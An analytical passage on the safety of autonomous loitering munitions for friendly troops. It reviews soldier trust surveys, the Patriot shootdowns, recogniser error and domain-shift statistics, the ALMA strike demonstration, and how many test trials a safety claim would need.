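A limit on the risk to any one group would be more convincing if somebody had asked the people in that group about it. Researchers have surveyed soldiers about drones and autonomous weapons several times since 2014. Few of their questions concern homing munitions, so applying the answers to a munition searching overhead requires some interpretation.

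### The Picatinny surveys

Picatinny Arsenal, the site of the 1965 meeting about fuzes, also has an army laboratory that studies how soldiers use new weapons. Between December 2023 and September 2024 its researchers questioned soldiers at live-fire shoots and mock battles, and some others online. The respondents came from several countries but were mostly American. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems*, summarise the results of four questionnaires:

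- 88 people answered 15 open questions, meant to guide engineers who build fully autonomous lethal weapons.
- 140 people rated how far they agreed with 10 statements about robots on the battlefield, armed or not.
- 22 people gave the confidence level that an AI would have to report before they acted on it. They did this for a human, a four-legged robot and a vehicle, at different phases of the kill chain.
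- 10 people tried out a similar questionnaire under two rules of engagement. Under "weapons tight", soldiers fire only at what they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they haven't identified as friendly.

That makes 260 completed questionnaires from what the paper counts as over 130 soldiers, so many people must have filled in more than one.

Some respondents would never use a lethal autonomous weapon, while others would let the machine identify, target and attack by itself. Respondents were generally more comfortable with AI that detects and identifies than with AI that kills. In free-text answers, they wanted at least 90 per cent accuracy in telling friend from foe. Some wanted 100 per cent accuracy in identifying friendly forces and civilians, with no chance of friendly fire. The confidence levels soldiers required from the AI started at about 60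 per cent, with means of 70 to 80 per cent.

Mezzacappa and colleagues warn readers to treat these thresholds with caution, because the two questionnaires about confidence levels drew only 32 responses in total. They call the analysis preliminary and say that a main goal was to find out which questions to ask. They also say that the questionnaires needed simpler wording and a clearer distinction between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons, and that future questions should be about specific systems soldiers have used, so that the answers depend less on speculation.

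The respondents were more concrete about control. Their requests included kill switches, self-destruct devices, emergency stops and a display of the system's status, according to *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations* (Mezzacappa, 2025), a presentation on the same surveys. The presentation also quotes one piece of advice for the designers, "Make sure the thing doesn't kill me."

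An emergency stop protects own troops only if the person holding it sees the danger in time and the munition still receives the signal. The crew of the armoured ambulance that drives into the search area at 06:12 has no emergency stop. Respondents also thought that soldiers would have to stay close to AI systems and watch them more carefully. Staying close is sensible with a ground robot, but with a loitering munition it would put more people within the weapon's reach.

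Soldiers also wanted to know how the system tells friend from foe, how accurately it does so, how often it succeeds and fails in similar missions, and what its safe and maximum ranges are. Decision-makers in particular wanted to try a system themselves in many different and adverse conditions, and after that they valued the word of soldiers who had done so. Mezzacappa and colleagues say that commanders also need test results from third parties with no stake in the outcome.

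Personal experience, which soldiers understandably put first, is a poor guide to rare and fatal errors. Suppose that under certain conditions a munition attacks own troops once in every 100 flights. A soldier who watches 20 such flights has about an 82 per cent chance of seeing no such attack (0.99^20 ≈ 0.82), and she will probably come away reassured. Hands-on trials are much better at exposing frequent problems, such as flat batteries and lost connections, which respondents also worried about.

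### Required score and required accuracy

The 70–80 per cent that soldiers want is a confidence score, which the software attaches to one detection, whereas the 90 per cent is a rate of correct answers over many detections. A munition can meet either demand without meeting the other, so the two figures can't be combined into a single range of 70 to 90 per cent.

Suppose a munition attacks whenever its score for "enemy tank" is at least 0.75, and that its scores are accurate. In 100 attacks, 80 have a score of 0.98 and 20 have a score of 0.75. About 78 of the first group and 15 of the second will be correct, so the munition is right about 93 per cent of the time, which is enough for the soldiers who asked for 90. Yet one in four of its low-scoring attacks hits the wrong thing. If own troops in unusual vehicles tend to produce the low scores, they bear most of that risk.

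A recogniser with badly inflated scores can reach the required score on every attack and still be right only 60 per cent of the time. A soldier who asks for a score of 80 per cent is assuming that somebody has checked the scores against how often the recogniser is right.

"Ninety per cent accuracy" is ambiguous. If 900 of 1,000 vehicles belong to the enemy and a recogniser labels all 1,000 as hostile, it is 90 per cent accurate but wrong about every friendly vehicle. The respondents who set a separate threshold for friendly forces avoided this problem, but no test can demonstrate the 100 per cent they asked for.

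The 22 people who gave required scores were also deciding when a soldier should act on the AI's report. A soldier can respond to a score of 0.75 by picking up binoculars or asking the neighbouring unit where its vehicles are, whereas an autonomous munition with the same threshold attacks. Someone who accepts 75 per cent for alerting a soldier hasn't necessarily accepted it for launching an attack.

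### Willingness to deploy alongside autonomous weapons

*Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Galliott and Wyatt, 2020) reports a much larger survey of willingness to serve near such weapons, but it did not cover thresholds. In early 2019, Galliott and Wyatt asked more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, nearly all aged 18 to 24, whether they would deploy in a team that used robots on a combat mission. They described four levels of independence for the robots.

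Only 3.3 per cent were unwilling or somewhat unwilling when a human controlled every function, and 6 per cent when the robot performed some preprogrammed functions by itself. The share who were willing or somewhat willing fell to 51.7 per cent for the third robot, which could make preprogrammed decisions about using force within predefined areas. The fourth robot fitted common definitions of a lethal autonomous weapon.

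The third robot is the closest to a homing munition with a fixed search area. Galliott and Wyatt match it to semi-autonomous weapons, but if such a robot picks its own targets inside the area, the American directive would class it as autonomous. A slim majority would have accepted it, but only 15.8 per cent were "willing", and the rest of that majority were "somewhat willing".

About 47 per cent of the cadets were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy with the fourth robot (41.9 per cent of navy respondents, 48.2 per cent of army respondents and 50 per cent of air force respondents). That is not a majority, though Galliott and Wyatt conclude that a "significant majority" would be unwilling. They may have counted people who were unsure, as they do in a note about army cadets' discomfort with the third robot. Willingness did drop, but roughly half the cadets hadn't ruled out serving beside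 a fully autonomous weapon.

When cadets were asked which risks mattered, over 86 per cent rated accurate targeting and identification as important, 83 per cent safety, 75.5 per cent loss of human control and 59.4 per cent unclear accountability. These answers rank the cadets' worries but don't give a designer a target to meet, since a cadet who calls safety important could have in mind a failure rate of one in 100 or one in a million.

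*Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports an experiment conducted in October 2023 with nearly 100 senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The officers read about a hypothetical war against a near-peer adversary in which American forces used a new AI-enhanced technology. Lushenko varied nine attributes of the technology at random, so he could estimate how much each one raised or lowered trust. Each officer read nine versions and rated their trust in the technology from 1 (strongly distrust) to 5 (strongly trust), which produced over 800 ratings.

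Trust was higher when the use was non-lethal, when humans supervised the system and when it rarely misidentified targets. It was also higher when the technology protected friendly forces, spared civilians, contributed to the mission and came under international oversight. It fell sharply for autonomous lethal systems. One officer wrote of wanting "precision above 95% accuracy" from strike systems without an accountable human. This is a single comment, and it is unclear whether the 95% refers to all identifications or only to the targets attacked.

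In November 2023 Lushenko repeated the experiment with nearly 500 American officer cadets. They trusted the technology more than the senior officers did, and they would accept more misidentified targets, particularly if the system contributed most to the mission's success. New lieutenants are likely to work much closer to these weapons than generals do, so an army can't assume that the people at greatest risk will judge them most strictly.

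Neither group represents the American military as a whole, as Lushenko acknowledges of his officers, and the scenarios were rather general. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, appears to analyse the same October 2023 survey as evidence about AI in strategic decision-making, whereas the earlier account was about partnering with machines on the battlefield. He argues that officers probably apply similar considerations at every level of war, and cites a 2025 study of senior British officers by Miron and colleagues, which had largely consistent results. That may be true of officers who plan campaigns, but an infantryman underneath a munition has a more personal stake.

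The soldiers who know loitering munitions best are probably those fighting in Ukraine, but their direct testimony is hard to get. *Autonomous Weapons and Soldier Morale*, an exploratory study, relies on secondary accounts partly for that reason. The survey evidence therefore comes mostly from trainees, staff college students and soldiers on exercises.

### What air controllers said about drones

Soldiers' stated preferences don't always match what they use in combat, and a 2018 argument over drones shows how hard it is to compare the two. In 2014 and early 2015, Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider asked about 450 American air controllers and observers, who help direct air strikes near ground troops, whether they preferred drones or crewed aircraft. The preference for crewed aircraft was strongest when the enemy was near and the risk of friendly fire was high. *Trust, Troops, and Reapers*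 (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018) quotes the original article as saying that almost 90 per cent preferred crewed aircraft under those conditions.

Macdonald and Schneider, in *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (2018), define confidence as the belief that an unmanned aircraft can do the mission and trust as the willingness to use it. Someone can have confidence without trust. They looked for experiences that turned confidence into trust and found none that were statistically significant. Respondents who had controlled armed drones in combat were no more favourable than those who hadn't. People who had dealt with drone crews more often seemed more favourable, but a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in nine.

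Anderson and colleagues, a team that included senior drone pilots, replied with combat records. In the battle for the Libyan city of Sirte, over 70 per cent of Reaper drone strikes were danger-close missions, some within 25 metres of friendly forces. They attribute this to the small warhead on the Reaper's missile, and say the bombs on most fighters would have killed the people they were meant to protect. They also object that the survey included observers who aren't certified to control air strikes.

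The two figures are compatible, because a controller may generally prefer a crewed aircraft and still call in a Reaper when it has the only weapon small enough for the job. The combat record shows that controllers were willing to use drones near their own troops, which is what Macdonald and Schneider meant by trust, but it doesn't show what they would have chosen with every option available. Neither result transfers easily to an autonomous munition, because a Reaper has a human crew that talks to the controller by radio.

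### Measuring trust during exercises

The Picatinny laboratory has tried to measure trust while soldiers handle real equipment. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe work with 114 soldiers at six events, from a table-top wargame to live fire. At one event, three groups used armed drones, which performed with varying success until all three broke.

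The researchers wrote a new trust questionnaire and ran a factor analysis, which groups questions that people tend to answer alike. One group concerned whether the device worked and followed the mission plan, another concerned negligence and danger, and a third compared the device with a soldier. The fourth made little sense, and the researchers concluded that the questionnaire might not measure trust clearly.

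The distinction between working and being dangerous is still suggestive, because it matches the one between reliability and safety, which a single trust score would hide.

### Trusting what a weapon will do, or why

Roff and Danks (2018) argue in *Trust but Verify* that soldiers rely on two kinds of trust and that autonomous weapons fit neither. The first depends on predictability, as when a soldier trusts a rifle because she knows what it will do. The second depends on understanding someone's values, beliefs and dispositions, which lets her trust a comrade in a situation they never rehearsed. In their slides, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, Roff and Danks call these thin and thick trust.

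Thin trust works only in known contexts, so it fails when a weapon adapts to new ones and becomes hard to predict. Thick trust is also hard to develop, because the weapon lacks human reasons that a soldier could understand. Roff and Danks conclude that, paradoxically, more autonomy brings less trust, at least in the near future. They suggest giving each weapon a specialist handler, training it with the whole unit, or changing development and procurement so that everyone involved understands it.

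Their argument concerns machines that respond to changes in context and plan beyond an immediate goal, which they expect in the near future. Thin trust could be enough for a much simpler munition that only searches a square for tanks, as long as the battlefield stays within what testers have tried. But the captured tank with a friendly crew is a new context even for the simplest recogniser.

A better reply may be that the soldier can trust the launching team instead. She can understand why the team would check for friendly vehicles before firing, and she then needs the munition only to stay inside its boundary. This doesn't help an allied patrol that has never met the team.

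### Over-trust and the Patriot shootdowns

Trust is warranted when a person relies on a system as much as the evidence supports. Over-trust is relying on it more than that, and under-trust is relying on it less.

The standard example of over-trust is from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft. Patriot's software classifies radar tracks and can handle most of an engagement by itself. On the night of 22–23 March, a battery near the Kuwaiti border destroyed a British Tornado and killed both crew members. The British board of inquiry found that the system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile. The Tornado's friend-or-foe transponder had probably failed, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide.

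On 2 April a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre attributes this to a false ballistic missile track. An officer ordered the launchers made ready without intending to fire, but they were in automatic mode and fired.

John Hawley, an army engineering psychologist who studied the shootdowns, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that automation had left crews to monitor the system, which people do poorly when failures are rare, and that their training hadn't given them the expertise to question it. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, likewise reported in 2005 that the army had trained operators to trust the software.

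That training suited a mass missile attack, but in 2003 the board counted nine missile attacks and about 41,000 coalition sorties. If the software had mistaken only one sortie in 2,000 for a missile, it would have raised about 20 false alarms alongside nine real ones, so roughly two in three alarms would have been false. The same software therefore deserved much less trust in 2003 than it would have during a mass attack.

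### Under-trust and calibration

Trusting a system too little can also get people killed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By the paper's account, the crew had rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft. A platoon that distrusts a well-tested homing munition might refuse to use it and attack a tank at close range instead.

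Kahn and colleagues tested both tendencies in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The cadets' trust was better calibrated than that of 702 demographically similar members of the public in nine countries. This comparison cannot prove that military training caused the difference, and a 12-minute survey doesn't put cadets under the pressure of a Patriot crew with one minute to act.

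In earlier research, people made more over-trust errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. A launching team that has seen 50 good flights may therefore become careless about checking the search area, and the munition's record would seem to justify this.

### What soldiers' willingness can settle

When the evidence for a munition's safety is thin, soldiers' reluctance to trust it is warranted, and training that removes this reluctance without adding evidence produces over-trust. But much of this literature treats distrust as a problem to overcome. King's College London's *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (2021) recommends long-term engagement to close "trust gaps", and Galliott and Wyatt recommend training that gets cadets used to autonomous systems.

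Surveys can establish what risk soldiers would accept, but not whether a munition is safe, because a good demonstration or a rumour can change soldiers' willingness to go near it without changing the risk. Researchers could tell drivers that a munition has a one in 1,000 chance of selecting their vehicle, then one in 10,000, and ask at each figure whether they would enter the search area. The answers would help a commander set a limit. To find out whether the munition meets that limit, testers would have to measure how often its recogniser and selection logic choose the wrong vehicle.

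## Reliability of target selection and the risk to own troops

A recogniser can be wrong in several ways, and only some of them endanger own troops, so testers have to count the kinds of error separately. Suppose they show it 300 objects: 100 enemy vehicles, 100 own vehicles and 100 things that are neither, such as tractors and burnt-out wrecks. It might label them like this (the numbers are invented):

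| What the object is | Label "enemy" | Label "own" | Label "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy vehicle | 95 | 2 | 3 |
| Own vehicle | 5 | 88 | 7 |
| Neither | 8 | 4 | 88 |

A *missed target* is an enemy vehicle that isn't labelled "enemy". The top row has 5. A *false alarm* is anything else that is labelled "enemy". There are 13 out of 200 here, or 6.5 per cent. Only 5 of the 13 are own vehicles. Attacking the other 8 would waste munitions and might kill civilians.

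*Precision* is the share of objects labelled "enemy" that are enemy vehicles, here 95 of 108, or about 88 per cent. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) defines it this way alongside *recall*, which here is the share of enemy vehicles that get the right label (95 per cent). *Calibration* is how closely the recogniser's confidence scores match how often it is right. If its scores for those 108 objects averaged 0.88, it would be well calibrated overall in this test. An average of 0.97 would make it overconfident.

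Overall accuracy is 271 out of 300, or 90 per cent. This appears to match what many soldiers asked for, but it does not measure the risk to own troops, because mistaking a friendly truck for a tractor lowers the figure exactly as much as mistaking the truck for an enemy vehicle.

Even the 5 per cent error rate on own vehicles is an average. If 20 of the 100 own vehicles were tracked ambulances, and 4 of the 5 errors were ambulances, the error rate would be 20 per cent for ambulances and 1.25 per cent for the other vehicles. Larwood and colleagues recommend breaking accuracy down by subgroup for this sort of reason.

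Some tests can't supply these figures. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tried ready-made detectors on military images but merged tanks, trucks, cars and buses into one class, "vehicle". That was sensible for finding out whether software trained on civilian pictures also works on military ones, but a detector could score perfectly without being able to tell a tank from a bus, let alone a friendly tank from a hostile one.

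### When own vehicles outnumber the enemy's

Precision also depends on the mix of enemy and own vehicles present. If a search area contains only 5 enemy vehicles and 20 own vehicles, and the rates are the same as in the table, the recogniser will on average designate 4.75 enemy vehicles (5 × 0.95) and 1 own vehicle (20 × 0.05) as targets. Own vehicles then make up about 17 per cent of designated targets (1 ÷ 5.75), even though the recogniser mistakes only one own vehicle in 20 for an enemy.

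In general, with *E* enemy vehicles, *F* own vehicles, recall *r* and an error rate *e* on own vehicles,

own share of designated targets = *Fe* / (*Fe* + *Er*).

If there were 20 enemy vehicles and 5 own ones, instead of the reverse, own vehicles would make up only 1.3 per cent of the targets selected by the same software. To get that share below 1 per cent with 5 enemy vehicles and 20 own ones, the error rate on own vehicles would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.24 per cent. The Patriot crews of 2003 had the same problem of own forces outnumbering enemy targets. On the ground, it could easily arise after a successful attack, when own columns drive through an area where a few enemy vehicles remain.

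The ratio of enemy to own vehicles also affects calibration. In a test with equal numbers of each, 95 of every 100 designated targets would be enemy vehicles, so an average score of 0.95 would be accurate. In the search area with 5 enemy and 20 own vehicles, the average should be 0.83. A single image cannot show how far to adjust the score, because that depends on the other vehicles in the area.

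A munition attacks only one of the vehicles it designates. If it picks at random, and its errors on different vehicles are independent, about 15 per cent of its attacks will be on its own side. (That's a little under 17 because the false designations come several at a time in some searches and not at all in others.)

The obvious remedy is to require a higher confidence score before an attack. Suppose this cuts the error rate on own vehicles from 5 to 1 per cent, but also cuts recall from 95 to 80 per cent. The recogniser then designates 4 enemy vehicles and 0.2 own vehicles on average, so own vehicles make up just under 5 per cent of those designated. However, it misses one enemy vehicle in five, which troops on the ground may have to deal with at close range.

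### The risk per sortie

A recogniser's mistake harms own troops only if several other things also happen. For one own vehicle and one sortie (a single munition's flight), the risk is a product of five probabilities:

risk per sortie = P(in reach) × P(detected) × P(misclassified) × P(selected) × P(hit)

Each factor is the probability of that step given that all the earlier ones happened. The values below are illustrative and don't describe any real munition.

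| Case | In reach | Detected | Misclassified | Selected | Hit | Risk per sortie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own vehicle always in reach | 1 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.63% |
| In reach in 5% of sorties | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.03% |
| Always in reach, recogniser 90% accurate on own vehicles | 1 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 3.2% |
| Always in reach, no enemy vehicle to select instead | 1 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.3% |

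This product is one estimate of *s*, the risk that a munition attacks the soldier's own vehicle. At 0.63 per cent, it is about six times the danger-close figure of 0.1 per cent. If the vehicle were always in reach and the other factors were unchanged, misclassification would have to be below about 0.32 per cent (0.001 / 0.315) to bring the risk under 0.1 per cent. At 90 per cent accuracy, misclassification is 10 per cent, about thirty times that limit.

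If the chance of a hit is 0.63 per cent per sortie and sorties are independent, a crew that stays in reach for 100 such sorties has about a 47 per cent chance of at least one hit. If the crew is in reach for only five of them, the chance is about 3 per cent. Reducing exposure from every sortie to one in 20 lowers the risk as much as reducing misclassification from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and is probably much easier.

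Missed targets, shown in the last row of the table, can also endanger own troops. A munition that fails to identify the enemy's vehicles keeps searching, and a misclassified friendly vehicle may then be the only candidate left. For the same reason, the risk to a friendly vehicle is greatest in an area with no enemy in it.

Multiplying probabilities taken from separate tests can misstate the risk to own troops, because the probabilities depend on one another. A vehicle under netting is harder to detect, but once the munition has detected it, the recogniser may be more likely to mislabel it. Own troops also tend to be in reach when they are moving through contested ground, which is when they are muddy, camouflaged and least like their photographs. An error rate measured on clean vehicles in the open is therefore the wrong one to use in the calculation.

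The other mistake is to confuse an error rate per image with one per encounter. Suppose the recogniser labels an own vehicle "enemy" in 2 per cent of images, independently each time. A munition that takes ten images and attacks on any single "enemy" label would attack that vehicle in about 18 per cent of encounters. One that takes three images and attacks only if all three are labelled "enemy" would do so in 8 encounters in a million. Neither figure is realistic, since successive images of the same muddy vehicle from the same side will mostly get the same label, right or wrong.

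### The Air Force recogniser of 2021

These calculations need an error rate, and the rate that testers measure may not hold in the field. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes the best-known military example, an experimental US Air Force recogniser. It first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant, and then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost straight above. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer, said that with the second sensor's data it was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

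The 90 per cent in Simpson's account was the algorithm's own confidence, and he called the algorithm "confidently wrong". The 25 per cent was its accuracy in an experiment after the sensor data changed. People sometimes retell this, not quite correctly, as a system that worked 90 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 25 per cent in the field. Military Times, in a later account that dates the case to 2021, also gives the 25 per cent as accuracy "in real conditions". The sensor, angle and number of missiles all changed together, so it is unclear from his account which change caused the failure. Simpson himself blamed the training data.

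This old anecdote about an experimental program doesn't establish how well any system performs in 2026, but it does show calibration failing along with accuracy. That combination is especially bad for a homing munition that attacks only when its score exceeds a threshold, because the threshold is supposed to hold it back in unfamiliar conditions. A recogniser that stays 90 per cent confident while it is wrong three times in four will still exceed the threshold.

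*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) examines ways to estimate a radar detector's performance from its own outputs when the new data has no labels. One common family of estimates still tends to come out too high once conditions have shifted, and the size of the error depends on how the detector's mix of labels has changed. The paper proposes a correction that compares the outputs with an outside reference, which may partly fix the problem. Without such a correction, a unit can't rely on its munitions' own confidence scores to check how well they work in new terrain.

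### Recognition under changed conditions in 2025 and 2026

*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) reports results for vehicle recognition with synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture of the ground from radar echoes. On one dataset with 40 classes of vehicle, a network identified 96.8 per cent of vehicles correctly in the scenes it had trained on and 22.8 per cent in new scenes.

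Part of the explanation is presumably that particular vehicles had stood on particular patches of ground when the radar flew over, and the network had learned to recognise the ground. The researchers blanked out the middle of each image in another standard dataset, removing the vehicle and leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. The network still identified the vehicle correctly 73.3 per cent of the time, about seven times the rate of guessing. When they removed the vehicles from the 40-class dataset, it was correct 63.3 per cent of the time, against 2.5 per cent for guessing.

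Images of the vehicle without the ground also gave high scores (98.5 and 87.3 per cent), so the vehicle carried enough information, although a network can do well without using that information. But the background explains only a little of the sharp fall in accuracy on the new scenes. When the researchers removed it from those scenes, accuracy rose from 22.8 to 30.8 per cent, close to the best published result of 33.6 per cent for that type of image.

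These figures aren't friendly-fire rates, because with 40 classes many errors would confuse one vehicle with another on the same side, which puts no one else at risk. The background effect is still worrying for own troops. If developers photograph own vehicles mostly at home bases and enemy vehicles mostly in the field, a recogniser could learn to classify a vehicle on a concrete apron as friendly and one beside a tree line as hostile. It might do very well in tests with similar pictures, then mistake own vehicles for hostile ones when they reach a tree line.

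Tests with thermal cameras gave similar results. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) trained detectors on one collection of images and tried them on others. On one collection, the FDR was 0.030 for a detector trained on that collection and as high as 0.760 for detectors trained on others. FDR presumably means false discovery rate, the share of detections that are false, in which case precision dropped from 97 per cent to as low as 24 per cent. Faults in the recordings and labels caused some of the trouble, and detecting small drones in the sky is a different problem from detecting trucks on the ground.

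Choosing the recogniser with the best score, or a larger one, may not solve this problem. In *SULAND v2* (2026), a benchmark for finding landmines on the surface, the ranking of the detectors changed between familiar and altered conditions, so the best detector on familiar data wasn't necessarily the best elsewhere. Larger models were also not consistently more robust than smaller ones of the same family. The computer that a munition's airframe can carry also limits the size of the model.

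*Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025), from a project that included the US Army Research Laboratory, reports that adapting detectors to new surroundings raised a standard detection score by 4 to 23 per cent over detectors trained only on the original surroundings. It lists differences in road network, vehicle types, light and camera angle among the changes that degrade detection. Andreas Hellander, who runs Scaleout Systems, a Swedish company that makes recognition software for drones, likewise says that a model trained in a desert won't work well in a city (quoted in TecnoAndroid, *Scaleout Systems*). He proposes to keep retraining the model, if possible producing several new versions in a single day or operation. Testers would then have measured the error rate of a version that the munition no longer carries.

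### Why own troops may be harder to recognise

A recogniser built to find enemy vehicles may be poor at recognising friendly ones, even though an army has plenty of access to its own. Its developers have good reason to concentrate on pictures of the enemy, so pictures of allied, captured and improvised vehicles may be scarce. The pictures may also be out of date, because a crew can quickly change its vehicle's outline, for example by welding a cage on top to stop drones.

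Training images of camouflaged vehicles can be scarce. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) uses 15 classes of military vehicle, with 24 training images for each. The researchers had pictures of camouflaged vehicles for only 7 of the 15 classes, and pictures of multi-spectral camouflage, one of the three types they tested, for only 4. Most of the pictures are close-ups from the ground, in which the vehicle is plainly visible. Foliage or netting covers the details that distinguish similar vehicles. The classes include the American M1A2, the German Leopard 2 and the Russian T-90, so confusing two of them could mean confusing friend and enemy. Soldiers who camouflage their vehicles well may therefore make it harder for their own munition to recognise them.

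Images of own vehicles would fix some of this, but not all changes are of the same kind. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) separates several:

- In a *covariate shift*, the inputs change, as when snow covers everything.
- In a *label shift*, the mix of classes changes while each class looks the same as before. Going from a test with equal numbers to a battlefield with 5 enemy vehicles and 20 own ones is a label shift. A class that the training data never contained, such as an ally's new carrier, can also cause one.
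- In a *concept shift*, the inputs stay the same and the correct label changes. This is the captured tank with a friendly crew.

Software that detects unusual images has a fair chance of flagging the snow but no chance of flagging the captured tank. It has some chance of flagging the new carrier, if the carrier looks different enough from everything in the training data.

Deception is worse than any of these, since the enemy chooses the conditions. An error rate from a test measures how often the recogniser fails when nobody is trying to make it fail. Larwood and colleagues note that adversarial attacks exploit systems in which a small change in input greatly changes the output, and that such weaknesses may be unavoidable. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of the radar field, lists stable performance under manipulated inputs and jamming as a requirement. An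 enemy would usually want its own vehicles to pass as harmless. That raises the number of missed targets, which can leave a friendly vehicle as the only candidate, as the table of sorties shows. If the enemy could make friendly vehicles look hostile, the misclassification rate might rise from 2 per cent to almost any level.

### One fault in every munition

Munitions with the same software are prone to the same errors. Suppose a unit launches ten in an operation, and each has a 1 per cent chance of attacking own troops. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such attack is about 10 per cent, and the chance of two or more is about 0.4 per cent. Now suppose instead that the only cause of error is a type of netting that the recogniser always gets wrong, and that own troops use it in 1 per cent of operations. Then all ten munitions attack own troops in one operation out of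 100, and none do in the other 99.

Both cases average 0.1 attacks per operation, so any risk figure that uses only the average is the same for both, even though a battalion commander would see a large difference between them.

Shared faults also make the usual engineering remedy, an independent safeguard, less effective, because a second munition that checks the first one's target with the same recogniser adds almost no protection. Human gunners can also share mistakes because they share training, but one gunner's fatigue doesn't tire the gunner in the next tank.

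An army can correct a thousand munitions with one update, provided somebody finds the fault, while retraining a thousand gunners takes much longer. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes a system for distributing such updates. Each battalion's ground station trains on what its drones have encountered, the stations combine their changes into a common model, and the new model goes out to individual drones or whole swarms. If one battalion meets a new type of camouflage, the others benefit. But if friendly vehicles are labelled "enemy" in one battalion's data, the error could spread to all the others in the same way.

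### The ALMA demonstration

In January 2026 a small drone flew over a snow-covered test range at Karlskoga in Sweden, found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The flight was part of the Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition (ALMA) programme run by the arms manufacturer BAE Systems Bofors, and Scaleout supplied the recognition software. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, the drone searched for about 200 seconds and finished the mission in under 320 seconds.

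People set the mission's parameters and pressed a button to start it. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* adds that a pilot stood by without intervening and that the drone had a continuous connection. Scaleout's claim that the drone doesn't need a radio link may still be true, but the flight didn't show what happens when the link goes down. BAE's release about the event doesn't mention the strike.

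The demonstration shows that every step from search to attack can run on a small, cheap aircraft with its own computer. This is an advance on the anti-radar Harpy, which only has to home on a transmission. Some companies with combat experience say they stop short of this. Every Ukrainian drone firm that spoke to Military Times said it leaves the final strike decision to an operator.

Scaleout's February account gives more technical detail, apparently about a separate flight at Karlskoga. Tom's Hardware treats the flight as separate, and the target types Scaleout lists are a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle, with no engineering vehicle. Two features of the design Scaleout describes affect the risk per sortie.

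The software ranks all detected objects with a weighted formula and keeps updating the ranking, so a higher-priority object that appears during the mission can replace the current target. The illustrative probability of 0.5 for "selected" assumed that a friendly vehicle and an enemy one were roughly equally likely to be chosen. With a ranking, the probability depends on what the recogniser mistakes the friendly vehicle for. A friendly truck misidentified as a command vehicle could be ranked first, even if it had only just come into view.

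The drone also works out distance from the label. It has one camera, so it compares how large an object looks with how large that class of object is supposed to be:

distance = focal length × real size / size in the image

If the recogniser mistakes a 7-metre truck for a 14-metre launcher, the truck will seem to be twice as far away as it is. Scaleout reports that its combined position estimates came within 1 to 2 metres of the target, but this accuracy presumably depends on a correct label. A wrong label could therefore put the wrong position on the map, and a soldier who checks it against the known locations of own troops might find no match. In *Trust or Bust*, a review of 45 articles on autonomous weapons, Cools and Maathuis (2024) consider it impossible to fully assure the reliability of such weapons, partly because subsystems interact in unpredictable ways. The effect of a wrong label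 on the position estimate can be predicted, but only if someone has thought of it.

Scaleout says that heavy fog challenged its detection models, but does not give a recognition error rate or the number of flights. Neither Scaleout nor the two news outlets mention friendly vehicles on the range. If there were none, the drone could not have made the mistake that matters most to own troops, which is attacking a friendly vehicle. Even if there was one and the drone left it alone, that single correct choice would rule out only error rates above 95 per cent, at 95 per cent statistical confidence.

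## How much testing would support a claim of safety

One correct choice by one drone is almost no evidence of safety, and the same arithmetic can be used to calculate how many correct choices would support a useful claim. A trial here is one flight in which a friendly vehicle is within the munition's reach, and a failure is an attack on that vehicle.

### The zero-failure bound

If the munition attacks the own vehicle with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of completing *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers who see no failures can rule out any value of *p* that would give such a clean run less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value they can't rule out is the 95 per cent upper limit. It satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so

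upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For large *n* this is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Solving for *n* instead gives the number of trials that each claim requires:

| Claim about the failure rate | Where the figure comes from | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | Round number | 299 | 473 |
| Below 0.1% | Danger-close line | 2,995 | 4,742 |
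| Below 1 in 95,000 | 90% chance that 10,000 munitions never attack own troops | about 285,000 | about 450,000 |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Fuze before the arming sequence | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

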